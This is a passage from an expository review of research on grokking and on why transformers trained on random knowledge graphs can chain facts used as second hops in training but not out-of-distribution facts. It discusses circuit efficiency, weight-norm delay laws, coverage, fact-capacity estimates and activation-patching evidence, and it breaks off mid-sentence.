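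Zhang and colleagues tested whether the early network has a single way of representing Boris. In a training chain, they replaced the bridge state with one for the same bridge, reached through a different fact. In the toy world, this means inserting the state from "David, teacher" into the query about Anna. Both states stand for Boris, so the answer should still be Clara. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a query with a different answer, in case the original state already held the memorized answer. The swap usually failed early in training, but began to work as accuracy on unseen ID chains rose.

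Ye and colleagues found the same trend by measuring how similar the states for one bridge are to each other. This similarity rose with ID accuracy in their 8-layer network, but in a network with 1.5 billion weights it levelled off early, while accuracy was still climbing. A consistent bridge therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, because the upper layers must also learn to use it.

### Two circuits that fit the same data

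It isn't obvious why a network that already gets every training example right should change at all. Wang and colleagues borrow their explanation from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, who studied modular arithmetic. The quantity that training reduces has two parts:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction error keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because a more confident correct answer has a lower error. Greater confidence requires larger logits, and these usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

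Suppose two circuits give the right answers on the training data. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Training can lower the loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other, even though training accuracy stays the same. If the more efficient circuit is the one that generalizes, test accuracy rises.

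Generalization comes late only if the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, one right on all inputs and one right only on the training data. The generalizing table took over late when it was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

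Their account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, while a circuit that computes modular addition handles it without any change. Varma and colleagues confirmed this on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

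The account also predicts that memorizing is more efficient below some critical dataset size, so a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough subset. In experiments, test accuracy did drop from near-perfect to near zero around a particular subset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay tested. Few theories of grokking have predicted such an odd result in advance, so this is good evidence for the account in modular arithmetic.

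### Counting facts in the composition task

Wang and colleagues didn't measure logits against weight norm in their own network. They compared how many facts each circuit would have to store.

At φ = 7.2, a memorizing circuit stores all 40,000 atomic facts and all 273,600 training chains, a total of 313,600 items. A generalizing circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of each fact that serves as a second hop in training. Only ID facts serve as second hops in training, so there are at most 38,000 copies. The generalizing circuit therefore stores at most 78,000 items, about a quarter as many as the memorizing circuit.

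For a graph with E entities, the memorizing circuit stores 20E + 19Eφ items and the generalizing circuit at most 39E. The ratio between them is

(20 + 19φ) / 39

Adding entities to the graph increases the number of items in both circuits by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. A higher φ changes that ratio because it adds items only to the memorizing circuit.

| φ | Training chains | Share of all possible ID chains | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit (at most) | Ratio |
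|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

If the count is a fair guide to efficiency, generalization should come sooner when φ is higher, and the number of entities should make little difference. Stronger weight decay should also speed up generalization, because it penalizes the less efficient circuit.

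Wang and colleagues' experiments agree with all three. Generalization came sooner as φ rose, and at φ = 18.0 the network reached 96.7% on unseen ID chains before it had finished fitting the training data. With φ fixed at 9.0, changing the number of entities left the gap between the training and test curves roughly constant. In separate runs with 2,000 entities and φ at 9.0, generalization came sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay.

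Wang and colleagues measured the delay for different graph sizes in passes through the data. A larger graph has more examples per pass, so the delay still grows when measured in optimization steps. Because every entity keeps 20 relations, raising φ also raises the share of possible chains in the training data. At φ = 18.0, only about one chain in twenty is left to test. The experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of this coverage.

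### Is there a critical amount of data?

Wang and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the distribution of the data, such as the ratio φ. They present the result on graph size as a correction to earlier work, including that of Varma and colleagues, which held that grokking depends on a critical amount of data.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In modular addition, the rule stays the same size however many examples there are, so more data always makes memorizing less efficient relative to learning the rule. Adding chains to a fixed graph has the same effect, and in that case a critical amount of data and a critical ratio are equivalent. Adding entities is different because it brings new random facts, which even a generalizing circuit has to store. Efficiency can explain both cases, and Wang and colleagues also rely on it.

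It is less clear whether there is a minimum ratio. Abramov and colleagues assume there is, since they define a set of facts as fully generalizable only if every relation in it exceeds some minimum ratio of inferred to atomic facts. The fact count gives no reason to expect a minimum. The number of distinct facts used as second hops can't exceed the number of training chains, so by this count the generalizing circuit never stores more than the memorizing one, even at a very low φ.

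Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) do give a reason in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their explanation depends on how much evidence the training data contain that two beginnings of a query are interchangeable. In the toy world, the training data include both Anna's teacher's teacher and David's teacher's teacher, and the answer to both is Elif. This is one piece of evidence that "Anna, teacher" and "David, teacher" behave alike. A network that treats them as interchangeable can answer the held-out question about David's teacher's landlord, because it has seen the answer for Anna's teacher's landlord.

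Chang and colleagues trained the same kind of 8-layer network on a two-hop task built from random functions. They grouped the unseen ID queries by how many such shared continuations supported them. The network generalized to well-supported queries much sooner, and it still lagged on poorly supported ones after very long training. With only 5,000 training examples, every test query had at least one piece of supporting evidence, but in practice one was not enough for the network to generalize.

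This account predicts Wang and colleagues' main results just as well as the fact count does. A bridge has about 19 outgoing ID facts, and each possible chain is in training with probability φ/19. Two routes to the same bridge therefore share on average

19 × (φ/19)² = φ²/19

continuations in training. That is 2.7 at φ = 7.2, 4.3 at φ = 9.0 and 17 at φ = 18.0. Again the number of entities has no effect. The tests of φ and graph size can't decide between the two explanations.

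Other results do separate the two accounts. Support varies from query to query, so it can explain why the network gets some unseen chains right earlier than others, which a single count for the whole network can't. In a related result, Ye and colleagues found that partway through training, accuracy was higher on test chains whose second fact had been the second hop in more training chains. But the effect of weight decay fits the efficiency account more naturally, because the amount of evidence depends only on the data. Both accounts could easily be true, with evidence making the general solution learnable and efficiency making it prevail over memorization.

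Chang and colleagues' results also limit the claim about size. In their task, the data needed for near-perfect ID accuracy grew as n^2.26, where n is the number of tokens, while the number of possible facts for each hop grew only as n². With ten times as many tokens, the network therefore needs about 1.8 times as many chains per fact. Their theory gives an exponent of 2.5 − 0.5/k for a learner that needs k shared continuations, so 2.26 corresponds to a k of about 2. The result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because a bridge in this task can have up to n continuations, so two routes to it overlap less often as n grows, while the number of continuations in Wang and colleagues' graph stays at 20.

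With 50 tokens, accuracy jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training examples. But Chang and colleagues measured accuracy 100 passes after the network had fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues' main run took over 1,000 more passes to generalize, so it would have looked like a failure by this test. A threshold like this therefore depends at least partly on how long the experimenters train the network before measuring accuracy.

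### Training on chains alone

Ye and colleagues trained a network only on ID chains, without any atomic facts. It still learned to answer unseen ID chains, but much later than a network that also trained on the ID facts. Neither network trained on OOD facts, so the comparison is fair.

The fact count correctly predicts that generalization comes later when ID facts are left out of training. With ID facts, the memorizing circuit stores 38,000 + 273,600 = 311,600 items and the generalizing circuit stores at most 76,000, a ratio of 4.1. Without them, the memorizing circuit stores only the 273,600 chains. The generalizing circuit still needs both copies of each fact, which must now be inferred from the chains, so the ratio falls to 3.6. This change is small, but the delay is clear. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that the atomic facts narrow down the form the bridge state can take, probably accounts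 for more of the delay.

They also tried a version that left out all the ID facts but kept the OOD facts, whose answers are the same entities. Early on, the network could answer some of the missing ID facts, as if it were representing bridges in readable form. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on unseen ID chains kept rising. A network can therefore learn to chain facts through bridge states that don't read as the bridge's name.

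### Is a count of facts a measure of complexity?

Wang and colleagues call the count a proxy for complexity, arguing that everything else in the circuits matters little once there are many facts, but they didn't check it against the weights. Varma and colleagues define efficiency by weight norm, and stored facts don't each add a fixed amount to that norm. A fact in the upper layers takes a hidden state as its input, while a memorized chain responds to three tokens, so the two may add different amounts. The fourfold advantage at φ = 7.2 could therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

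Complexity can be estimated more directly from the weights. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) rounded a network's weights and replaced its matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without noticeably changing the loss. They then compressed the network with an ordinary file compressor and used the file size as an upper limit on its complexity. On modular arithmetic, this size rose as the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without regularization (weight decay or other pressure towards simpler weights) stayed complex and never generalized.

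The efficiency account predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes only from networks of one or two layers on modular arithmetic. The regularized networks also had added noise and a penalty on complex matrices, so weight decay wasn't the only regularizer. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that several proxies for complexity fall together when the network generalizes, and presents the link between complexity and generalization as a hypothesis about transformers. Nobody appears to have measured this on the composition task, although Wang and colleagues released saved networks that would allow it.

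DeMoss and colleagues also doubt that weight norm is the right quantity. Small weights can still store a lot of detail in their exact values, so weight decay alone doesn't guarantee a simple solution.

### Does weight norm set the length of the delay?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the role of weight norm into a formula. If a memorizing solution has larger weights than a generalizing one, and weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction per step, then

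delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and the two norms belong to the memorizing and generalizing solutions. With the AdamW optimizer, the weights can shrink faster than ηλ. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity (a task about whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones), the delay scaled with each term roughly as the formula predicts.

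For Wang and colleagues' settings, 1/ηλ is 1/(10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 100,000 steps. The arithmetic networks had squared-norm ratios between 7.5 and 28.5, whose logarithms are about 2 to 3.4. If the ratios here were similar, the formula would predict a delay of a few hundred thousand steps. The actual delay was almost 700,000 steps, which is reasonably close given that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The formula fits the runs with different graph sizes less well. It has no term for the number of examples, so at a fixed norm ratio it predicts the same delay in steps, but Wang and colleagues found that the delay stays about the same in passes through the data.

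Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), much of the same group, tested the role of weight norm in a follow-up, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They held a small network's weight norm at a chosen level throughout training on modular addition. The network generalized at every level in the main range they tested, but the time it took grew exponentially with the norm. Weight norm therefore controlled how fast the network generalized and did not act as a threshold.

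The result was different when the network included layer normalization, which rescales hidden states so that the size of the outputs depends less on the size of the weights. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-2 design, which has layer normalization, so we can't assume that either the exponential law or a simple measure of logits per unit of weight norm applies to their model.

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their account incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, and Wang and colleagues also cite both weight decay and a built-in bias of the optimizer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that some networks trained without weight decay began to generalize and then abruptly stopped, because rounding errors in the softmax had reduced the gradients from many training examples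 to zero. Some of the benefit of weight decay may therefore come from keeping training going. Wang and colleagues saw faster generalization with stronger weight decay, which supports the efficiency account, but other explanations predict it too.

### Why does the network memorize first?

Efficiency explains why a network would eventually rely on the generalizing circuit, but not why that circuit takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues list this as an open question.

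The internal measurements suggest why generalization comes late in composition. Memorizing a chain improves the network's predictions immediately, whatever else the network has learned. Storing a second-hop fact in the upper layers helps with many chains only if different routes to the bridge produce similar states at r1. But training on the chains does little to make those states similar until the upper layers use them. Each half of the circuit depends on the other, so both would improve slowly together, as they did in the 8-layer networks.

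More chains per fact should weaken this obstacle, because each second hop then appears after many different first hops. At φ = 18.0, the delay was almost gone. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that looped transformers trained quickly on enough chains use the same reasoning path as those that grokked.

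## Why does chaining fail on facts that were never chained in training?

By the end of training, the network answers nearly every unseen ID chain but no OOD chains, even though it recalls individual OOD facts just as reliably as ID facts. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to where the network stores its facts.

### The layer argument

Take the OO query "Clara, teacher, landlord". The network has trained on both facts separately: Clara's teacher is Elif, and Elif's landlord is Boris. It still can't chain them, for the following reasons:

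1. The second lookup happens late. The network finds the bridge, Elif, in layers 1 to 5, so only layers 6 to 8 are left to look up Elif's landlord.
2. Layers 6 to 8 have their own weights. They can't use a fact that only the lower layers store.
3. Training puts a fact in the upper layers only if this lowers the loss. The lower layers can already answer the single-fact query "Elif, landlord". A second copy helps only if some training chain uses the fact as its second hop.
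4. No training chain uses an OOD fact. The network therefore stores "Elif's landlord is Boris" only in its lower layers, and these have already run by the time it has found Elif.

The argument also explains why longer training doesn't help. During grokking, the network replaces many memorized chains with a smaller number of second-hop facts, which take less weight to store. No training example requires an upper-layer copy of an OOD fact, so adding one would save no weight, and weight decay would penalize it.

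On OOD queries, the first lookup still seems to supply Elif to the upper layers, so the chain probably doesn't break there. Wang and colleagues found that S[5, r1] encoded the bridge and S[5, r2] encoded the second relation, just as on ID queries, though they give no percentages. Ye and colleagues measured how often they could read the bridge from layer 5 when the first hop was an OOD fact. They could do so in 81.3% of cases once their network had learned to answer unseen ID chains, and in 99.8% of cases late in training.

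So the second lookup is the step that fails. The check doesn't show whether it fails because the upper layers lack the fact, as proposed in the layer argument, or because they can't use the bridge entity in the form they receive.

### Four types of query

The lower layers store every atomic fact, because the network has to answer each one on its own, so any fact should work as a first hop. The upper layers store only facts that have served as second hops in training, and no OOD fact has. By the layer argument, then, whether a chain succeeds should depend on its second hop in all four types of two-hop query.

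Wang and colleagues tested only II and OO queries. Ye and colleagues tested all four types on data of the same size with the same φ of 7.2, and Zhang and colleagues later did the same.

| Type | Example | First fact in lower layers? | Second fact in upper layers? | Prediction | Result in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | David's teacher's landlord | yes | yes | success | success |
| OI | Elif's landlord's landlord | yes | yes | success | success, but later |
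| IO | Boris's landlord's teacher | yes | no | failure | failure |
| OO | Clara's teacher's landlord | yes | no | failure | failure |

Ye and colleagues divide training into three phases. The 2024 study had already observed the first two, memorization and then grokking on unseen II queries. In the third, slower phase, the network learned to answer OI queries. It did not go on to learn the other two types.

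In the replication by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was perfect on II queries and rose above 80% on OI queries, but it stayed near zero on 3,000 IO queries and 1,987 OO queries. They trained for 3.5 million steps with 4,096 examples per step, about 14 times as many examples as in the longest run of the 2024 study. This makes it even less likely that the second hop only needs more training.

These results narrow down the 2024 finding. Both facts in an OO query are OOD, so a failure could come from either hop, or only from the combination. The OO test also covers under 3% of the chains in the graph that include an OOD fact. The network eventually answers most of the OI chains, so it can chain a fact it has never used in an inference if that fact comes first, but a single OOD fact in second place is enough to break a chain.

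Training on an atomic fact also trains the first hop of any chain that begins with it, because the chain and the atomic query share the same state at r1. The second hop doesn't benefit in this way, because Elif enters the atomic query "Elif, landlord" as a token at the bottom of the network, but in "Clara, teacher, landlord" Elif exists only as a hidden state in the middle layers.

Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries illusory for this reason. They argue that the network benefits from an accident of the input format and hasn't learned to transfer atomic facts into chains. That seems too harsh, since a first hop only requires the network to look up a stored fact and pass on the result, which it does. But they are right that the success is little evidence of how the network would handle a stored fact in any other position.

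### When OI queries fail too

The layer argument doesn't explain why the network learns to answer OI queries so late, or why it sometimes never does. Ye and colleagues kept the total number of atomic facts fixed and varied the share of ID facts. With 80% ID facts, the network learned to answer OI queries. With 50% or 30%, it still learned to answer II queries, but its accuracy on OI queries stayed low. OI accuracy also stayed near chance when they removed all the ID atomic facts, leaving only the OOD facts and the training chains.

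In each of these runs, the lower layers should have held the first fact and the upper layers the second. Having both facts in the right layers is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The bridge state that an OOD fact produces must also resemble the one ID facts produce for the same entity. A larger network with 1.5 billion weights did learn to answer OI queries, but its accuracy fluctuated widely.

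Chains of three facts follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues tested them on a smaller graph of 1,000 entities and 10,000 atomic facts, 80% of them ID. Three hops give eight types of query, because each fact can be ID or OOD. The network improved substantially only on the two types in which the second and third facts were both ID, whether the first was ID or OOD. The layer argument predicts this too, because each lookup after the first needs a copy of its fact further up the network.

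### Keeping a fact out of second place

An OOD fact differs from an ID fact in two ways: it has never been a second hop, and it has never been part of any inference. According to the layer argument, only the first difference matters for the second lookup. Ye and colleagues separated these differences with an omission experiment. They picked a set of ID facts and removed every training chain that used one of them as its second hop, but still allowed those facts to appear as first hops.

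The network consistently failed on test chains that ended with one of these facts. Its performance on other queries didn't change, even when one of these facts came first. Ye and colleagues got the same result whether they trained the network on chains alone or also included all the atomic facts. In the second case, the network had trained on each of these facts by itself and as the start of a chain, but it still couldn't use them at the end of one.

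This is the best behavioural evidence for the layer argument, because the network succeeds with a fact in one position and fails with it in the other, even though the fact's familiarity, relation and entities are the same in both. The result also fits the earlier finding that the network learns test chains sooner if their second fact has been the second hop in more training chains.

The network can meet the requirement that Ye and colleagues call a "query-level training match" without having seen the exact query. To identify David's teacher's landlord, it needs some training chain that ends with Boris's landlord, and Anna's teacher's landlord is enough in principle.

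### How many ID facts never come second?

In ordinary training data, some ID facts also never appear second in a chain, just by chance. None of these studies gives the number, but it can be roughly estimated from how Wang and colleagues sample their chains.

"Boris's landlord is Clara" can be the second hop after any ID fact that leads to Boris. The 38,000 ID facts lead to 2,000 entities at random, so the number that lead to Boris roughly follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent random events) with a mean of 19. Zhang and colleagues counted the incoming facts for every entity in their graph, including OOD facts, and the counts do cluster around 20. Each possible chain is in the training data with probability φ/19. The number of training chains that end with Boris's landlord is then also roughly Poisson, with a mean of 19 × φ/19 = φ, and the chance that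 there are none is

P(never a second hop) ≈ e^(−φ)

| φ | Share of ID facts that never come second | Expected number out of 38,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.7% | about 1,040 |
| 5.4 | 0.45% | about 170 |
| 7.2 | 0.075% | about 28 |
| 9.0 | 0.012% | about 5 |

These facts count as ID, but the layer argument predicts that the network will fail on every chain that ends with one, just as it does with OOD facts. The same share of unseen ID chains, e^(−φ), should end with such a fact. At φ = 7.2, the network would miss about two questions in a test of 3,000 for this reason, too few to notice in a score close to 100%. At φ = 3.6, it would miss about 80, and accuracy should level off near 97%. If the remaining errors fell mostly on chains that end with these facts, that would further support the layer argument.

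The near-perfect ID scores come from training data so dense that almost every fact comes second in some training chain. By the same estimate, about 61% of facts would never come second at φ = 0.5, which is close to the ratio in the Wikipedia-based questions before Abramov and colleagues added to them. Real facts don't form a random graph, so the true share could be quite different.

### Does the network store facts twice?

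If the network keeps one copy of a fact for each hop, it should run out of capacity after fewer facts than a network that needs only one copy. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) used this prediction in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* to test for double storage without looking inside the network. They started from an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a thoroughly trained transformer can memorize about 2 bits per weight.

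The training data described between 1,000 and 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, chosen at random, and four properties such as a birth city. The networks trained on questions in a fixed English template, with ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Most networks had four layers, and they ranged from 250,000 to 15 million weights, small enough for the facts to fill their capacity.

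With N people and R relations, naming one person takes log₂ N bits. Leaving aside the properties and the people's names, a network could answer all the two-hop questions in three ways:

| Method | Bits needed | Relative size for R = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize every two-hop answer separately | N · R² · log₂ N | 17 |
| Store every fact twice, once for each hop | 2 · N · R · log₂ N | 2 |
| Store every fact once and use it for both hops | N · R · log₂ N | 1 |

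For each method, Johnston and colleagues used a network's remaining error to calculate how many bits it must have learned, and compared this with the limit of 2 bits per weight. Double storage fitted far better than either alternative. When the networks wrote out the bridge before answering, the results moved closer to what single storage predicts. The layer argument also predicts this shift, because writing out the bridge sends it back through the lower layers, where the first copy is.

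The method also identified networks that had only memorized. With 4 relations per person instead of 17, some small networks stored about as much information as separate memorization would require, and they failed on every kind of held-out question.

The evidence for double storage is indirect. In the same training setup, one-hop questions gave a capacity of only about 1.6 bits per weight. If that is the real limit, estimates near 2 bits that assume double storage are too high, and the average fact has somewhat fewer than two full copies. Networks with 12 layers showed a less consistent trend, although the researchers had tuned their training settings for four layers.

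Measuring capacity also doesn't show where the copies are. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to look for the bridge and found no clear sign of it. The bridge was barely easier to read than any other person related to the first one, and no easier in networks that could chain facts than in networks that had memorized the answers. In the 8-layer networks, by contrast, the bridge was clearly readable at layer 5.

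Their generalization tests agree with the layer argument about the second hop but not about the first. The networks failed on facts that training chains never used as a second hop, but also on facts that training chains never used as a first hop. The first-hop failure conflicts with the success on OI queries.

The format of the questions may be the reason. In the data used by Ye et al. and Zhang et al., an atomic query ends with its relation, so the network must produce the answer at the same position where a chain needs the bridge. The English template puts a question mark between the relation and the answer, so a network can learn to look up single facts at the question mark, which comes too late to help with the first hop of a longer question. The small networks may also have had too little spare capacity.

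### Is the evidence missing from the data?

According to the layer argument, the failure comes from the architecture. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) look for the limit in the training data instead, in *The Coverage Principle*, an earlier version of their study of pattern matching. Their explanation depends on how much evidence the training data provide that two query fragments are interchangeable. They call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the fragments share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every shared context.

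A query is within the coverage of the training data if a series of swaps between equivalent fragments can turn it into a training query. The coverage principle states that if a learner generalizes only through such swaps, the training data do not constrain its answers to queries outside the coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so this limit would apply to any architecture that generalizes this way.

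In their experiment with 50 tokens, accuracy on queries outside the coverage stayed at chance (1 in 50) through 50,000 passes over the data. This is weak evidence about OOD facts, because at least one of the two lookups in each query had never appeared in training in any form. The functions were random, so no learner could have known the answer. The network that fails on OOD chains, by contrast, has trained on both of the facts it needs.

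The principle can still apply to the 2024 task if two single-fact queries with the same answer count as evidence of equivalence. "Elif, landlord" and "Anna, teacher" both give Boris. Replacing the first with the second turns the OI query "Elif, landlord, landlord" into the training chain "Anna, teacher, landlord", so the OI query is covered. The IO query "Boris, landlord, teacher" is not covered, because other queries that give Clara could replace "Boris, landlord", but no training chain ends with Clara's teacher. For these swaps, coverage and the layer argument lead to the same predictions.

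But swapping "Boris, landlord" for "Clara" would solve the IO query, because it leaves the atomic query "Clara, teacher", which the network answers correctly. The full dataset has plenty of evidence for such swaps. An average ID fact is the first hop in about seven training chains, and each chain has the same answer as an atomic query about its bridge. The formal definition of coverage excludes these swaps because it only compares fragments at the same positions in queries of equal length.

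The training data contain evidence that "Boris's landlord" and "Clara" are interchangeable, and a learner that used it could answer IO queries. An ordinary transformer has trouble using this evidence because the token "Clara" enters at the first layer, while the model computes Clara from "Boris, landlord" only in the middle layers, which have different weights. Chang and colleagues treat the reuse of one function at several positions as a separate route to generalization that can reach beyond coverage, and give weight sharing as an example.

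*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also argues that the usual meaning of "unseen" is too crude. It defines a test combination of functions as out-of-distribution only if its overall mapping from inputs to outputs differs from that of every combination in training. The label "ID" is similarly too crude for chains of facts, since it shows whether a fact was used in any training inference but not whether it was ever the second fact in a chain.

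## Is the second hop missing a stored fact or a readable input?

According to the layer argument, the second hop fails on an OOD fact because layers 6 to 8 have no stored copy of it to look up. Zhang and colleagues place more emphasis on training. They argue that the network has the knowledge it needs, but training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to start a lookup from an internal representation of the bridge.

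In the IO query "Boris, landlord, teacher", the bridge is Clara and the answer is Elif. On the missing-copy account, the upper layers receive a usable state for Clara but don't store the fact that Clara's teacher is Elif. On the unreadable-input account, the network can retrieve that fact when it is given the token "Clara", but the hidden state that represents Clara is in a form it can't use for the lookup.

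Most of the results so far fit both accounts. Under either one, chains should fail when the second fact is OOD. Training on a chain that ends with Clara's teacher should help, since it both writes the fact into the upper layers and trains them to retrieve it from a hidden state. Writing out the bridge should also help, because "Clara" then enters at the bottom of the network, where the fact is stored, as a token, the form of input those layers were trained on.

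The two accounts' predictions differ in only two cases. If the upper layers store the fact but the bridge arrives in an unfamiliar form, only the missing-copy account predicts success. If the upper layers don't store the fact but the bridge arrives in a form they handle well, only the unreadable-input account does.

The stored fact and the readable input are hard to separate, though. In a key-value memory, the key determines which inputs can retrieve a fact, so a copy of the fact in layer 7 is useless to a chain if its key responds only to a form of "Clara" other than the one the first hop produces.

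### Readable does not mean usable

Ordinary causal tracing can show that a hidden state affects the model's answer, but not what the state represents. Ye and colleagues devised a stricter test, cross-query semantic patching. They insert a hidden state from one query into another and count the patch as successful only if the model gives the answer that should follow if the state represents the bridge.

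Suppose again that Anna's boss is David and David's landlord is Elif, so the network answers "Anna, boss, landlord" with "Elif". The researchers take the state at "teacher" from a query beginning "David, teacher", which should stand for Boris, David's teacher. They insert it at the "boss" position, in the same layer, and let the network continue. If the state stands for Boris and the upper layers can use it, the answer becomes "Clara", Boris's landlord. Any other answer counts as a failure, even if it differs from "Elif".

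While the network was only memorizing, this test almost never succeeded at any layer or position, even though the bridge was already easy to read from layer 5. Ye and colleagues read it either by applying the logit lens directly or by inserting the state into a random query and decoding it after the remaining layers had processed it.

| Source of the bridge state, and method | Memorizing | Answers unseen II queries | Also answers OI queries |
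|---|---|---|---|
| ID fact, read directly | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| OOD fact, read directly | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| ID fact, read after the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OOD fact, read after the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

So the bridge is readable from the state in 92.1% of cases before the network can chain anything new. Training on single facts is enough to make the state readable, but a chain also needs layers 6 to 8 to combine that state with another relation at the next position.

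The middle column is relevant to OI queries, which the network still fails at that stage. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference in readability between the two kinds of bridge state. This holds for the readings after the remaining layers (99.9% and 98.6%), but the direct readings differ by 17.5 percentage points. For about one OOD fact in six, the name seems to become readable only after layer 5, which may be too late for the second lookup. Slow first lookups could therefore explain some of the OI failures, but not most, since over 80% of these bridges are readable in time.

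### When the states for one entity converge

Similarity between states might predict success if readability doesn't. Ye and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how alike the states for one bridge are. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

For each bridge b, let c_b be the average of the layer-5 states that ID facts produce for it. The two scores are

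ID cohesion = average of cos(h, c_b) over states h produced by ID facts

OOD alignment = average of cos(h, c_b) over states h produced by OOD facts

Both are then averaged over all bridge entities. ID cohesion rises with accuracy on unseen II queries. OOD alignment starts to rise later and tracks accuracy on OI queries.

Many quantities rise during training, so two rising curves are modest evidence of a link. The larger network, with 1.5 billion weights, provides a better test because its OI accuracy fluctuated widely, and OOD alignment fluctuated with it. In chains of three facts, alignment at the first bridge also tracked accuracy on chains where only the first fact was OOD.

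However, the scores have no baseline. If the states for all entities drifted in the same direction, both scores would rise even if the network got no better at telling the entities apart. ID cohesion also starts above zero, because each state contributes to the average it is compared with. For 19 states at right angles to one another, the score would be 1/√19, or about 0.23.

Chang and colleagues avoid the first problem in their task with random functions. They take the average similarity between states that share an intermediate value and subtract the average similarity between states that don't. Their network also formed distinct clusters, which were tighter for queries with more supporting evidence in the training data.

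Zhang and colleagues add causal evidence from their swapping experiment, in which they replaced one bridge state with another for the same entity. Swaps using states from OOD facts began to work later than those using states from ID facts, and their success rose with OI accuracy. Random noise in the same place reduced accuracy, so the network's output depended on that position.

### One ingredient without the other

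OI queries can distinguish the two accounts because their second fact is an ID fact, which the upper layers should store. When Ye and colleagues used only 50% or 30% ID facts, the network answered unseen II queries but not OI queries, and OOD alignment stayed low. With 80% ID facts, OOD alignment and OI accuracy rose together. The upper layers in the failed runs must have stored facts for use as second hops, since the network answered II queries, but they couldn't use them when the bridge came from an OOD fact, as the unreadable-input account predicts.

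Ye and colleagues regard the success at 80% as a side effect of this alignment. In their account, when ID facts are a large enough majority, the states from OOD facts end up in the clusters that ID facts form. No training example requires this, which would explain why the success is fragile.

IO queries are the opposite case. In the toy world, Clara has no outgoing ID facts, but in the full graph an entity like her has about 19. The full graph's training data would contain about seven chains beginning "Boris, landlord". Because of causal masking, the state at "landlord" is the same vector in all of them and in the IO query "Boris, landlord, teacher". The upper layers already combine this vector with other relations to produce correct answers. They have also handled "teacher" as a second relation in over a thousand training chains.

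Both inputs are therefore familiar, but accuracy on IO queries stays near zero. The upper layers lack the connection between this pair and Elif. The facts are random, so the network can't infer Clara's teacher from her landlord or her doctor. It has to store the answer in a layer that runs after it has identified Clara.

For the dataset that Wang and colleagues designed, this is a strong argument that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact. When layers don't share weights and the fact is random, saying that the upper layers were never trained to retrieve it from a hidden state is the same as saying that they lack a copy. The argument is weaker for experiments that put the OOD facts in a separate graph, because the entities there have never served as bridges in training.

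### What the upper layers do with a single fact

Training on "Clara's teacher is Elif" adjusts all eight layers, yet the upper layers don't learn the fact. Zhang and colleagues propose that this is because the upper layers have nothing left to look up. By layer 5, the state at "teacher" already represents Elif, so the later layers only need to convert it into the form that the output layer expects.

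They tested this by fitting a linear map, a single matrix W, so that

S[8, r] ≈ W · S[5, r]

where r is the relation in a single-fact query. They fitted W on some facts and tested it on others. The predicted states were very close to the real ones. At the last position of two-hop queries, the fit from layer 5 was much worse, and it improved gradually for later layers.

The success on held-out facts matters more than the linearity, because a matrix fitted to one set of random facts can't contain the answers to another set. The layer-5 states must already contain those answers, so the upper layers seem to add little information about single facts. This supports the missing-copy account by showing why ordinary training leaves the upper layers without the fact.

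The poor fit on two-hop queries is less informative. At layer 5, the bridge is still at the r1 position, so the state at r2 doesn't contain it. No function of that state alone, linear or not, could reliably predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues take the poor fit as a sign that the upper layers must combine information non-linearly, but it shows only that necessary information arrives later.

Their attention-blocking experiment suggests the same timing. Blocking the upper layers also slightly reduced accuracy on single facts, so those layers may still complete a few single-fact lookups.

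### Training the upper layers on hidden states

If the upper layers never learned to look up OOD facts, researchers can try teaching them directly. Zhang and colleagues started from their fully trained network and gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the OOD facts. For "Clara's teacher is Elif", the procedure in the full graph would be:

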